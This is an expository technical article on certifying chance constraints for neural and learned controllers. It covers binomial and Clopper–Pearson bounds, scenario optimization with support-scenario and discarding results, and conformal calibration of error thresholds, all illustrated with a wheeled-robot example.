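# Scenario optimization and conformal calibration for verifying chance constraints in learned controllers

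## Chance constraints and what a finite sample can prove about them

A chance constraint requires that some condition hold with at least a stated probability under random conditions. Engineers who build controllers, the programs that turn a machine's measurements into commands, use chance constraints where absolute safety is impossible because a gust or a sensor error can always be larger than anyone planned for. If the controller contains a neural network, they can rarely calculate the probability from the controller's equations, so they run it under many randomly drawn conditions and reason from the outcomes. Two bodies of theory support that reasoning. Scenario optimization uses the sampled conditions to choose the controller, while conformal calibration uses held-out samples to set an error threshold for a trained model without changing the model.

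Charnes and colleagues formulated the first chance-constrained program in 1958, before either scenario optimization or conformal calibration existed, according to Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*. For decades, most methods worked only for particular families of probability distributions, because computing the probability exactly requires integrating over all the uncertain quantities at once. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Sampling avoids the integral but introduces a new source of error, because a finite sample can by chance make violations look rarer than they are.

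### One robot, one run, one score

For example, a small wheeled robot with a neural controller might have to cross a cluttered room while staying at least 30 cm from every obstacle. Each run lasts 20 seconds and the network issues 50 commands a second, so a run has 1,000 time steps. The scenario δ contains all the randomness in a run, which consists of the robot's starting position and velocity and the whole sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise and wheel slip. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, set up their tests this way for a cartpole (a cart that balances a pole) and a quadrotor drone, drawing the initial state uniformly from a chosen region and pairing it with a random disturbance signal. Given the network and the scenario, the simulator produces exactly one trajectory.

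Write x for the design, meaning the d numbers that the engineer can adjust, here the network's weights. The score g(x,δ) is 30 cm minus the smallest distance to any obstacle at any moment of the run. A run that comes within 22 cm of a table leg scores +8, and a run that never gets closer than 45 cm to anything scores −15. The chance constraint is then

$$P\{g(x,\delta)\le 0\}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon,$$

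where ε is the risk level. The violation probability V is the probability that a new scenario gives a positive score, P{g(x,δ) > 0}, so the constraint amounts to V ≤ ε.

Geng and Xie combine several requirements into one score by taking the maximum of the separate constraint functions, which is positive whenever any one of them is. The robot needs a combined score because it could keep its distance by never moving. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which tests controllers that vendors supply as black boxes, also prevents this by counting an episode as a failure if the controller exceeds its safety budget or misses its goal.

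Average performance is a poor substitute for V. Curcio and colleagues trained four controllers for comparison using reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and reward. All four converged to similar total rewards, but on the smaller cartpole test region they violated the safety limits in 2.55 to 13.66 per cent of scenarios.

### Two layers of probability

Any guarantee from samples involves two probabilities. The first is V, the probability that the next run goes wrong. The second is the probability that the N sampled scenarios were unrepresentative enough to make the conclusion about V false. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, call these two "layers" and concede that one can reasonably object to having both, since classical control theory offers certainty when the model is accurate.

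How the design was produced determines which quantities are random in the outer layer. If the engineer froze the network before drawing the samples, V is a fixed but unknown number, and only her estimate of it varies with the draw. If she used the samples to optimize the design or calibrate a threshold, V varies too. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) therefore write V as a function of the sample set in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*.

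A marginal guarantee averages over the outer layer: E[V] ≤ ε, where the expectation runs over all the samples that might have been drawn. It is the same thing as a bound on the chance of a violation when the samples and the next run are both still to come. A PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct") keeps the layers apart:

$$P\{V\le\varepsilon\}\;\ge\;1-\beta.$$

Here the outer probability runs over the draw of the samples, and β is the failure probability of the guarantee.

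The difference between a marginal and a PAC guarantee matters to anyone who owns a single robot. Suppose a design procedure produces a flawless robot from nine sample sets in ten, and from the tenth a robot that violates its distance constraint in one run out of ten. The average violation probability is 1 per cent, so a marginal guarantee holds at ε = 0.01, but a PAC guarantee at the same ε holds only with β = 0.1. By Markov's inequality, when the mean of V is 1 per cent, the chance that V reaches 10 per cent is at most one in ten, and this example attains that limit. An operator with a large fleet, each robot designed from its own samples, might accept the marginal guarantee, but a hospital that buys one robot has more use for the PAC guarantee.

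Both kinds of guarantee need an assumption about how the samples relate to one another and to the next run. Samples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if they all come from the same distribution and knowing some of them tells you nothing about the others. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) defines samples as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. I.i.d. samples are always exchangeable, but exchangeable samples may not be independent. Suppose a technician picks one floor at random each morning and makes all the day's runs on it. The runs are exchangeable because their order doesn't matter, but they aren't independent because they share a floor. If one floor in twenty is so slippery that the robot always breaches its distance, and it never does on the others, then V for a run on a newly picked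 floor is 5 per cent. Yet on nineteen days out of twenty the technician will see no breaches, however many runs she makes.

Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantees that Calafiore derives, but the counting argument below needs independence. In simulation, GS and colleagues achieve this by resetting the simulator before every episode and drawing the initial state and all the noise afresh. Independence is harder to achieve on hardware. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as ways in which robot trials become correlated.

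### Counting the violations of a fixed design

Now freeze the network, draw N fresh scenarios and count the k runs with a positive score. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, point out that certifying the safety of a fixed system in this way is a classical problem in statistics, the estimation of a binomial proportion. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "violation" with probability V. If that probability were v, the chance of seeing at most k violations would be the binomial tail

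$$B(k;N,v)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}v^{i}(1-v)^{N-i}.$$

The tail shrinks as v grows, since a robot that violates the constraint more often is less likely to produce so few violations. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, introduced in 1934, is the value of v at which the tail equals β, or 1 if k = N. For any larger v, the observed count or a lower one would have probability less than β.

The bound falls below the true V only if the observed count k satisfies B(k;N,V) < β. If k* is the largest such count, the probability of observing k* or fewer violations is B(k*;N,V), which is less than β. So the bound is wrong with probability at most β for every N and V, whatever the robot's dynamics or the distribution of the disturbances. The usual normal approximation lacks this guarantee. With zero violations, its standard error is zero, so it gives the bound V ≤ 0, which no finite number of runs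 can justify.

Software usually computes the bound through the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The link comes from a small thought experiment. Scatter N points independently and uniformly over that interval. At least k+1 of them land at or below ε exactly when the (k+1)th smallest does. The number that land there is binomial, and the (k+1)th smallest point follows a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and N−k. Hence

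$$1-B(k;N,\varepsilon)=F_{\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\,N-k)}(\varepsilon),$$

where F is the cumulative distribution function. Setting the tail equal to β turns the Clopper–Pearson bound into the (1−β) quantile of Beta(k+1, N−k), which is the form that GS and colleagues use.

Dietrich and colleagues estimated a reachable tube, the set of states that a system passes through over a time interval, and tested it on 1,500 fresh trajectories. Of these, 138 (9.2 per cent) left the tube. With β = 10⁻⁹, the correction raised this rate to a bound on V of 14.4 per cent.

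For a safety requirement the interesting case is k = 0. The tail then has a single term, and V ≤ ε follows with confidence 1−β as soon as

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N}\le\beta .$$

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, dividing the logarithms gives ln(10⁻⁶)/ln(0.99) ≈ 1,374.6, so the robot needs 1,375 clean runs. Dietrich and colleagues quote an approximation in which zero violations in N runs give a bound of at most ln(1/β)/N. Because β enters through its logarithm, lowering it a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, raises the requirement only to 2,062 runs. Lowering ε tenfold at the original β raises it to 13,809. Curcio and colleagues verify their controllers at ε = β = 0.01, which requires only 459 runs. A single violation among the 1,375 runs would raise the bound from 1.00 to about 1.21 per cent, and the robot would miss its target of 1 per cent.

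The number β describes the test procedure. If someone repeated the validation many times, the bound would hold in at least a fraction 1−β of the repetitions. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels et al., 2026) interprets β this way and proves the same bound for controllers of systems with unknown dynamics. Its theorem requires that nobody used the validation scenarios to design or adapt the controller, and it covers only one test of one controller. An engineer who tries ten networks and keeps whichever passes has ten chances to accept a bad one by luck, so the paper divides β by the number of attempts allowed. With ten attempts and an overall β of 10⁻⁶, each network would need 1,604 clean runs.

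### What 1,375 clean runs leave open

The 1 per cent violation rate applies to whole runs. Each run is scored by its worst moment over all 1,000 time steps, so one brief breach makes the whole run a violation, just as Dietrich and colleagues count a trajectory that leaves the tube at any instant. A violation rate of 1 per cent per time step would be a far weaker property. If the steps were independent, nearly every run would contain a breach. The steps are strongly dependent, because a robot that is close to a table leg now will still be close to it a fiftieth of a second later, so 1,375 runs do not amount to 1,375,000 independent samples. A small risk per run also accumulates over long use. At V = 0.01, the probability of at least one breach in a hundred independent runs is 63 per cent.

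The bound limits how often breaches occur, but not how severe they are. Within the permitted 1 per cent, the robot may drive straight into a wall. Dietrich and colleagues show that in high dimensions it helps little to assume that the score changes smoothly, by at most L units for each unit the starting state moves. If the starting state is uniform over a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, a smaller ball with 1 per cent of the volume has radius 0.01^(1/n). This is 0.1 for n = 2 but 0.68 for n = 12, the dimension of the quadrotor's state in the experiments of Curcio and colleagues. The score can rise from the edge of the smaller ball to its centre, so the worst breach can reach 0.68 L even though V is only 1 per cent. By their argument, ensuring that the worst breach is below a level γ by sampling alone takes at least (L/γ)ⁿ samples, which is 10¹² for γ = L/10 in twelve dimensions. They conclude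 that turning a sampled bound into a worst-case proof is seldom worth the sampling it requires.

Finally, V is defined only for the distribution from which the scenarios were drawn. *A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to controllers for robots in contact with objects, and states that its guarantee does not cover other contact models or physical hardware. If the real floor is slipperier than the simulated one, the robot has a different V, and the 1,375 runs provide no evidence about it. Runs on the real floor would provide that evidence, but few laboratories can do many of them. Twenty successes in twenty trials is a respectable result in robotics, but as *Physical AI* notes, it gives a two-sided 95 per cent lower bound of 83.2 per cent on the success rate, so the failure rate could still be about one in six.

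## How the scenario approach certifies a design with the samples that shaped it

A bound from a test on fresh samples makes no use of the runs that went into building the design, which is a drawback when runs are scarce. Calafiore, Campi and Garatti showed that, for a large class of problems, the same runs can both shape the design and bound its violation probability, so none need to be held back for a test. The engineer optimizes the design against N sampled scenarios, and a formula she can evaluate before drawing them gives a bound that applies to whatever design results. Calafiore and Campi (2005) proved an early version of the result in *Uncertain convex programs*. It holds for any distribution of the disturbances, known or unknown, as long as the samples are drawn independently from it.

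### The convex scenario program

A scenario program minimizes a cost subject to one constraint for each sampled scenario:

$$\min_{x\in\mathcal X}\; c^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,\delta_i)\le 0,\qquad i=1,\dots,N.$$

Here 𝒳 is a convex set of permitted designs, and g must be convex in x for every δ. So if two designs both satisfy a scenario, every blend of them does too. How g depends on δ doesn't matter, so the simulator behind it may contain a neural network, friction and collisions.

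The weights of the robot's network can't play the part of x, because the robot's distance from a table leg is not a convex function of them. The engineer can, however, freeze the network and tune a few numbers around it. Suppose the robot follows fixed routes through the room, and staff must decide how much floor to clear on either side. At time step t of a run, the robot is e_t centimetres off its route, where the plan calls for speed v_t and turn rate ω_t. She allows a margin of x₁ + x₂v_t + x₃ω_t, so that d = 3, and scores the run by

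$$g(x,\delta)=\max_{t}\,\{e_t-x_1-x_2v_t-x_3\omega_t\}.$$

Each term in the braces is linear in x, so their maximum is convex. We minimize the average margin over the routes, since wide margins waste floor space. If staff keep the furniture at least 30 cm plus the margin away from each route, every run that stays inside its margin also stays at least 30 cm from the furniture.

### Why at most d runs hold the solution in place

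Suppose the margin has the simpler form x₁ + x₂v and each run has one constant speed v. Each run is a peg on a board, with its speed on the horizontal axis and its largest deviation on the vertical. The margin is a straight line that must lie on or above every peg, and the program makes it as low as possible at the average speed. This is like lowering a ruler onto the pegs and pressing down at that speed. The ruler comes to rest on two pegs, one slower than average and one faster. Removing any other peg leaves the ruler where it is, but removing either of these two lets it drop. These two runs are the support scenarios, and there would still be only two if the board had 20,000 pegs.

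Calafiore and Campi prove that a convex program with d variables never has more than d support scenarios. The proof is short for two variables. Suppose that three scenarios, A, B and C, all supported the optimum x*. Leaving out A would then allow a lower-cost design a that satisfies every scenario except A, and leaving out B or C would allow similar designs b and c. The designs with a given cost slightly below that of x* form a line in the plane, and a, b and c can each be moved straight towards x* until they lie on this line. Because x* satisfies every scenario and the constraints are convex, each design still satisfies the scenarios it satisfied before the move. One of the three designs now lies between the other two; suppose it is b. Both a and c satisfy scenario B, so by convexity b does too. But then b satisfies every scenario at a lower cost than the optimum, which is impossible.

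### From the support scenarios to a bound on the mean

The limit on support scenarios gives a bound on V almost at once. Imagine drawing N+1 scenarios, setting one aside, designing against the other N and checking whether the design violates the one set aside. Repeat this for each of the N+1 scenarios in turn. If the scenario set aside is not a support scenario of the program with all N+1, leaving it out doesn't change the solution, so the design satisfies it. At most d of the N+1 checks can therefore fail. Each check confronts an N-scenario design with a scenario that played no part in it, so it fails with probability E[V], and

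$$E[V]\;\le\;\frac{d}{N+1}.$$

This is a marginal guarantee, which conformal prediction also yields by a ranking argument. Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality to turn it into a PAC guarantee, which requires N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 scenarios. For three margins (d = 3), ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, that is about 300 million. Optimization software limits how many constraints one can impose, so they recommended moderate values of ε and β at the design stage. They also described an optional check of the finished design on a much larger fresh sample, which takes little computation because it involves no optimization.

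### The distribution of V

In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced the Markov step with a far sharper result. For every convex scenario program,

$$P\{V>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;B(d-1;N,\varepsilon).$$

The right-hand side is the same binomial tail used earlier for counting violations, with d−1 in place of the count. The bound holds with equality for fully supported problems, where the solution has exactly d support scenarios with probability one for any sample of at least d scenarios. Therefore, no general bound that depends only on N and d can be tighter.

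Their proof for fully supported problems starts from a design built on only d scenarios, with violation probability V_d. Take any m ≥ d scenarios. Exactly one group of d supports the solution, and by symmetry each of the possible groups is equally likely to be that one. A given group supports the solution when the design built from it alone satisfies the remaining m−d scenarios, which for a given V_d has probability (1−V_d)^{m−d}. Adding up over the groups gives

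$$\binom{m}{d}\,E\big[(1-V_d)^{m-d}\big]=1\qquad\text{for every } m\ge d.$$

These equations determine every moment of V_d, and the only distribution with those moments is P{V_d ≤ v} = v^d. This distribution does not depend on the robot or the disturbances. The same grouping argument with N scenarios shows that V follows a Beta distribution with parameters d and N−d+1. Its mean is d/(N+1), so the earlier bound on the mean is also exact for these problems.

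When fewer than d scenarios support the solution, Campi and Garatti enlarge it from a point to a ball that touches the boundaries of d constraints. The ball violates at least as many scenarios as its centre, so an upper bound on the ball's violations also holds for the design. They also shift the constraints by small random amounts to break up coincidences among them, then let the shifts shrink to zero.

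Two of their examples show the difference between an equality and a bound. The first draws 1,650 points in the plane from an unknown density and finds the strip of least vertical width that contains them all. Because a strip has three parameters and the problem is fully supported, the probability that the strip captures at least 99 per cent of the density is exactly 1−B(2;1650,0.01), or about 1−10⁻⁵. The second finds the smallest disc around the points. A disc also has three parameters, but two far-apart points can support it without a third, so 1−10⁻⁵ is only a lower limit on the probability. An older bound, applied to the same disc, gives a confidence of −47.4. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the binomial tail requires 2,942 scenarios and the older bound requires 8,675.

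Finding the smallest sufficient N takes a numerical search, but a Chernoff bound, a standard exponential estimate of how unlikely a low count is, leads to an explicit formula. *On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs* (2009) applied this technique to the tail. For d−1 ≤ Nε, the tail is at most exp(−(Nε−d+1)²/(2Nε)), and setting this no larger than β shows that

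$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\Big)$$

is always enough. Geng and Xie call this form looser but handy. As in the test of a fixed design, β enters only through its logarithm, while each further variable adds 2/ε runs.

### A certificate for three margins

For the robot's margins with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the explicit formula gives 3,364 runs. The exact tail gives 1,905, 530 more than the 1,375 clean runs a fixed design needs. The engineer simulates 1,905 runs with independently drawn routes and disturbances, then solves a linear program with three variables and 1,905,000 inequalities, one for each time step of each run. The thousand inequalities from each run count as a single scenario.

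Suppose the solution is 4 cm, plus 6 cm for each metre per second of speed, plus 2 cm for each radian per second of turning. When the plan has the robot travelling at half a metre per second and turning at one radian per second, the margin is 9 cm and the furniture must stand 39 cm from the route. The certificate guarantees, with confidence at least 1−10⁻⁶, that a new run drawn in the same way has at most a 1 per cent probability of ever leaving its margin. Averaged over all the sample sets she might have drawn, that probability is at most 3/1906, or 0.16 per cent.

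This calculation does not depend on the number of random quantities in a run. A grid over the disturbances, by contrast, would have to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations even if each of the 1,000 time steps had only two possible disturbances. Calafiore and Campi count this independence from the dimension of δ among the main advantages of random sampling.

The certificate applies to the solution that the program returns. Rounding the margins up is safe because it can't increase V, but if the engineer trims a margin by hand because it looks generous, the theorem no longer applies to her design. Earlier bounds from Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which measures how flexible a family of designs is, can cover every design that satisfies the sampled constraints. Calafiore and Campi point out that this breadth may make the bounds conservative, and that they can't be applied to some convex programs. The value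 of d doesn't include choices that the engineer makes after looking at the runs. If she tries ten formulas for the margin and keeps the one with the lowest objective value, she has to divide β by ten, just as she would for ten attempts at a test.

A low V also gives little information about how a design's objective value compares with that of a design that is safe in every possible scenario. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example that minimises a single variable x, which must be at least 1,000,000 if δ falls in a set of probability one in a million, and at least 0 otherwise. A worst-case design sets x to 1,000,000. With 1,905 samples, the chance that any of them lands in the rare set is about 0.2 per cent, so the scenario program nearly always returns 0, and V is then one in a million. For a company that can accept this risk, the scenario design is much better. But Wang and Jungers,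 in *On objective function value performance of the scenario approach under regularity conditions*, study problems in which the objective is itself the physical quantity of interest, such as the growth rate of a switched system. For these problems, they need more than the bound on V to limit the gap in objective value, so they add assumptions about how smoothly the constraints vary with δ.

### Discarding the worst runs

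One run in which a wheel briefly jams can widen the margins on every route. The engineer may prefer to remove a few such runs and accept a weaker bound. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, worked out what this costs. She fixes the number r of discards in advance, removes r scenarios by any method she likes, and re-solves. If the final solution violates every discarded scenario, then

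$$P\{V>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;\binom{r+d-1}{r}\,B(r+d-1;N,\varepsilon).$$

The upper limit of the tail rises from d−1 to r+d−1, as one would expect after r known violations. The combinatorial factor accounts for the designer choosing the discards with hindsight. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) illustrates this with the problem of finding the shortest interval that contains N random numbers. The two variables are the interval's endpoints. To discard r numbers, she can take anywhere from 0 to r of them from the left end and the rest from the right, which gives r+1 options. With d = 2, the factor is also r+1. If she picks the shortest of the r+1 intervals, it may be short by luck, and the bound allows for this by adding up the failure probabilities of all of them. With one variable, she can only discard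 from the top, so the factor is 1.

The factor grows quickly with d. For 30 discards, it is 31 with two variables and about 212 million with ten. The bound is still usable because β enters through its logarithm, but a larger factor requires more samples.

Romao and colleagues remove the factor by taking away the choice. In their cascade, the engineer solves the program, discards the support scenarios, solves again with the rest, discards the new support scenarios, and continues until r are gone. Each batch contains d scenarios, so r must be a multiple of d. If a program has fewer than d support scenarios at some stage, other scenarios fill up the batch. For the interval, each stage removes the smallest and the largest number, and there is only one possible outcome. The bound becomes

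$$P\{V>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;B(r+d-1;N,\varepsilon).$$

The proof relies on a compression set, a small subset of the samples that yields the same design. Here it consists of the r discarded scenarios and the d that support the final solution, since running the cascade on these r+d scenarios alone produces the same design. The samples therefore behave as they would in a fully supported program with r+d variables. Unlike the 2011 theorem, this proof does not require the final solution to violate the discarded scenarios. O'Sullivan and colleagues derive the matching bound on the mean, E[V] ≤ (r+d)/(N+1), for fully supported programs.

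For the robot's three margins and six discards, the factor is 28. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the 2011 bound requires 3,517 runs, while the cascade requires 3,085. The cascade saves 432 runs, but the engineer can no longer choose to discard the six runs whose removal would narrow the margins most. She may well prefer the 2011 bound if runs are easy to collect and floor space is scarce.

### Reading the risk from the support scenarios

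The bounds so far assume up to d support scenarios. If the engineer can prove beforehand that there will never be more than some smaller number h, she can replace d with h in the binomial tail. Geng and Xie describe this refinement and warn that the smallest valid h, called Helly's dimension, is often hard to calculate.

Wait-and-judge, a method that Campi and Garatti published in 2016, avoids the calculation. She solves the program first, counts the support scenarios s, and then looks up the risk. In the version that Geng and Xie review, she chooses β beforehand and solves, for each possible s, the equation

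$$\frac{\beta}{N+1}\sum_{i=s}^{N}\binom{i}{s}t^{\,i-s}=\binom{N}{s}t^{\,N-s}$$

for its single root t(s) between 0 and 1. With ε(s) = 1−t(s), the probability that V exceeds ε(s) is at most β. The risk level is now itself a random number, since it depends on how many support scenarios the sample happens to have.

For the three-margin design, this gives a weaker guarantee than the 1.00 per cent available in advance. With N = 1,905 and β = 10⁻⁶, the risk bound is 1.30 per cent for three support scenarios, 1.17 per cent for two and 1.03 per cent for one. Replacing d with the observed s in the binomial tail would give lower figures, but they would be invalid because s depends on the same samples as the design.

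Wait-and-judge is useful when d is large and few scenarios support the solution. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of fifty terms, such as speed, turning, floor slope and battery charge, with non-negative weights. At a corner of a linear program, the number of active constraints equals the number of variables. If 47 weights are zero, their lower limits account for 47 of the fifty active constraints, and only three runs support the solution. The guarantee in advance for d = 50 is 4.7 per cent. Wait-and-judge gives 1.30 per cent, the same as it gives for three variables and three support scenarios.

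If the resulting risk is too high, Geng and Xie suggest drawing more scenarios and repeating the procedure until the risk is low enough. The engineer then has to divide β among the rounds she allows herself.

### Where the assumptions give way

Without convexity, the number of variables no longer limits the number of support scenarios. Suppose the robot has to stop as early as possible along a corridor, so the stopping point is the only variable (d = 1), and each run rules out one short stretch. Three slightly overlapping stretches at the start of the corridor push the stopping point beyond the last of them. Removing any one opens a gap where the robot could stop sooner, so all three are support scenarios. In a longer chain of such stretches, every stretch would add a support scenario. Training a network's weights against scenarios has the same problem, so the theory needs other ways to count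 support scenarios there.

Even the three margins avoid this problem only because they don't influence the runs. A network that steers partly by what its camera sees may drive differently once staff have moved the furniture. If it does, the deviations e_t depend on x, the score may no longer be convex, and the 1,905 runs recorded before the move no longer show how the network drives. The certificate is sound if the furniture beside the route doesn't affect the network's driving. Otherwise, the engineer has to treat the rearranged room as a new problem.

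The theorems also assume that the program has exactly one solution. If several solutions tie, Campi and Garatti (2008) pick the one closest to the origin, and the bound still holds. It is a little harder to handle a program with no solution, which happens when every sampled point is slower than average and the cost has no minimum. Calafiore and Campi show that the bound on the mean still holds if the designer rejects such a set of samples and draws again. She can also avoid the problem by putting upper and lower limits on the margins.

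Degeneracy is harder to notice. A program is non-degenerate if the support scenarios alone reproduce the solution. Suppose the software rounds every deviation to a whole centimetre, and the ruler touches three pegs in a row, two on the slow side and one on the fast side. Removing either slow peg leaves the ruler in place, so only the fast peg meets the definition of a support scenario, yet the ruler can't balance on that peg alone. The count used in wait-and-judge would then be one, although the design depends on more than one scenario. Repeated copies of a logged run have the same effect, because removing one copy changes nothing. The 2008 bound still holds in such cases if the set of designs that satisfy the scenarios always has nonzero volume. Wang and Jungers note that some control problems meet neither this condition nor the alternative, non-degeneracy.

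The i.i.d. assumption is most doubtful when the scenarios come from recorded data. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) build a controller that plans from recorded inputs and outputs instead of a model of the machine. To keep the outputs within limits, they add scenarios made from the controller's past prediction errors. The controller stores these errors in a buffer and draws one at random, independently, for each time step of each scenario.

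Given the buffer, these draws are i.i.d. by construction, so the binomial tail applies to them. But it bounds V, the violation probability, only for errors drawn from the buffer. If the buffer holds fifty errors, drawing 10,000 scenarios from it tightens the bound for those fifty but adds no information about the disturbances they missed. Drawing each step's error separately also destroys any pattern in time. A steady crosswind may push an aircraft the same way for ten steps in a row, but if half the stored errors point each way, ten independent draws all agree in direction only once in 512 scenarios. In simulations of a Boeing 747 and of two connected water tanks, Zieglmeier and colleagues report markedly fewer violations than with the standard version of their controller. This is good evidence that the scenarios help, but it doesn't establish the risk level ε for the real disturbances.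 Establishing that would require whole error sequences recorded on independent occasions.

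## How conformal calibration sets one threshold on a frozen model

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the bounds for convex scenario programs can't certify it. Engineers who use conformal prediction train the network by any method, without certifying the training. They then freeze the network and calibrate one number, a limit that its error will rarely exceed.

In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey this approach for control engineers and argue for it. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-hard, and many methods work only for particular types of network. Calibration uses only the network's errors, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of weights, on convexity or on how well the training went, although a badly trained network gets a large limit.

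### From recorded walks to a radius

Suppose people now walk through the robot's room. To help the robot avoid them, a second network uses the start of each walk to forecast the person's position at each of the next 20 time steps. Staff have recorded several hundred walks by different people on different days.

The engineer uses the split form of conformal prediction, which begins by dividing the walks at random into a training set and a calibration set of N walks. She trains the forecasting network on the training set and freezes it. She then runs it on each calibration walk and computes a nonconformity score, here the largest distance at any time step between the actual position y and the forecast ŷ:

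$$R_i=\max_{t}\,\lVert y_t^{(i)}-\hat y_t^{(i)}\rVert .$$

Finally, she sorts the scores and takes as her threshold q the p-th smallest, where

$$p=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The nominal conformal level α is the violation rate she is willing to accept on average. With 100 walks and α = 0.05, p is 96, so q is the fifth-largest error. If p is greater than N, no such error exists and q is infinite, which is valid but useless as a threshold. A finite threshold therefore requires N ≥ (1−α)/α, or at least 19 walks for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01.

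### Why the rank of a new score is enough

Now a new person walks through the room, and the network's forecast has an error R₀. If this walk is exchangeable with the N calibration walks, R₀ is equally likely to take any of the N+1 places when all the scores are sorted together. It is at most q exactly when it takes one of the first p places. Without ties, this has probability p/(N+1), which is at least 1−α because of how p was rounded. Ties can only raise the probability. Writing V for the probability that a new walk's error exceeds q, we have

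$$E[V]\le\alpha .$$

In conformal prediction, this marginal guarantee is called marginal coverage. The formula has N+1 rather than N because it counts the new walk along with the N calibration walks. With 100 calibration walks, the 95th-smallest score would cover a new walk with probability only 95/101, or 94.1 per cent, which falls short of 95 per cent coverage. The rank argument also shows that, without ties, the coverage is at most 1−α+1/(N+1), so q is not much larger than it has to be.

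The survey by Lindemann and colleagues includes a check in which a simulated robot has to reach two locations measured only by noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and α is 0.05. They repeated the procedure 500 times, each time with a fresh calibration set and one new test case. The new error was at most the threshold q in 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 per cent of the repetitions for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases. A percentage from 500 trials typically varies by about one point by chance, so all three results are consistent with the theoretical guarantee of at least 95 per cent.

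### How V varies between calibration sets

The robot's owner has one calibration set and will use the same q for every run. For this case, *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a PAC guarantee on V over the draw of the calibration set, known as a calibration-conditional guarantee. Like the test of a fixed design, it requires independent samples.

Let r = N−p be the number of calibration scores above the threshold. It depends only on N and α, and it equals ⌊α(N+1)⌋−1. Assume that the scores have a continuous distribution, and let c be the error that a new walk exceeds with probability exactly ε. Then V exceeds ε when q lies below c, which happens when at most r of the N calibration scores are above c. Each score is above c with probability ε, independently of the others, so

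$$P\{V>\varepsilon\}=B(r;N,\varepsilon).$$

V follows a Beta distribution with parameters r+1 and N−r, by the link between the binomial tail and the Beta distribution. Its mean is (r+1)/(N+1). If scores can tie, the binomial tail is an upper bound on the probability. Vovk's result holds for any fixed training set, and he shows that it also follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions, which goes back to a 1941 paper by Wilks. Calafiore derives the same distribution by treating q as the solution of a scenario program with one variable and r discards.

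The smallest calibration set for α = 0.01 shows how much V can vary. With 99 walks, q is the largest of the 99 errors, and the average of V over calibration sets is exactly 1 per cent. But V exceeds 1 per cent whenever all 99 walks happen to have errors below c, and the probability of that is

$$0.99^{99}\approx 0.37 .$$

So more than a third of calibration sets give a threshold that new walks exceed more than 1 per cent of the time. That rate, V, is above 2 per cent for about 14 per cent of calibration sets and above 5 per cent for about one set in 160. These figures assume continuous scores. If the tracking system rounds errors so coarsely that many tie, the figures become upper limits.

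Vovk also observed this variation in a spam filter. He randomly split 4,601 emails into 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and set α to 0.05. Over eight such splits, the error rate on the test emails ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent. Only part of this range comes from V. The Beta distribution gives V a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and the small test sets add about as much variation again.

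### Lowering α to reach a PAC guarantee

To obtain V ≤ ε with confidence 1−β, the engineer keeps ε as her target and runs the calibration at a lower nominal level α. She finds the largest r for which B(r;N,ε) ≤ β and sets

$$\alpha=\frac{r+1}{N+1}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the smallest calibration set that works has 1,375 walks. It allows r = 0, so α is 0.073 per cent and q is the largest error. With 3,085 walks, r can be 8, so α rises to 0.29 per cent and q is the ninth-largest error. At α = 0.01, q would be the 30th-largest error of the same 3,085 walks, so the confidence requirement makes the radius larger. As N grows, the permitted α approaches ε and this increase in radius shrinks.

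Vovk gives a simpler formula, α = ε − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its mean. The formula is convenient for moderate ε but very wasteful for small ε. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, it gives a positive α only when N exceeds 69,000. Software can evaluate the binomial tail directly, so there is little reason to use the formula for a strict safety requirement.

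Setting α equal to ε is a common shortcut, but it doesn't ensure V ≤ ε with high confidence. The mean of V is then close to ε, so V exceeds ε for nearly half of all calibration sets. For α = ε = 0.01, the confidence is 63 per cent with 99 walks and 54 per cent with 999, and it tends to 50 per cent as N grows. More walks bring V closer to 1 per cent but don't push it below. Rounding helps a little at some sample sizes. With 198 walks, q is still the largest error and the confidence is 86 per cent, the most any finite threshold can give at this setting.

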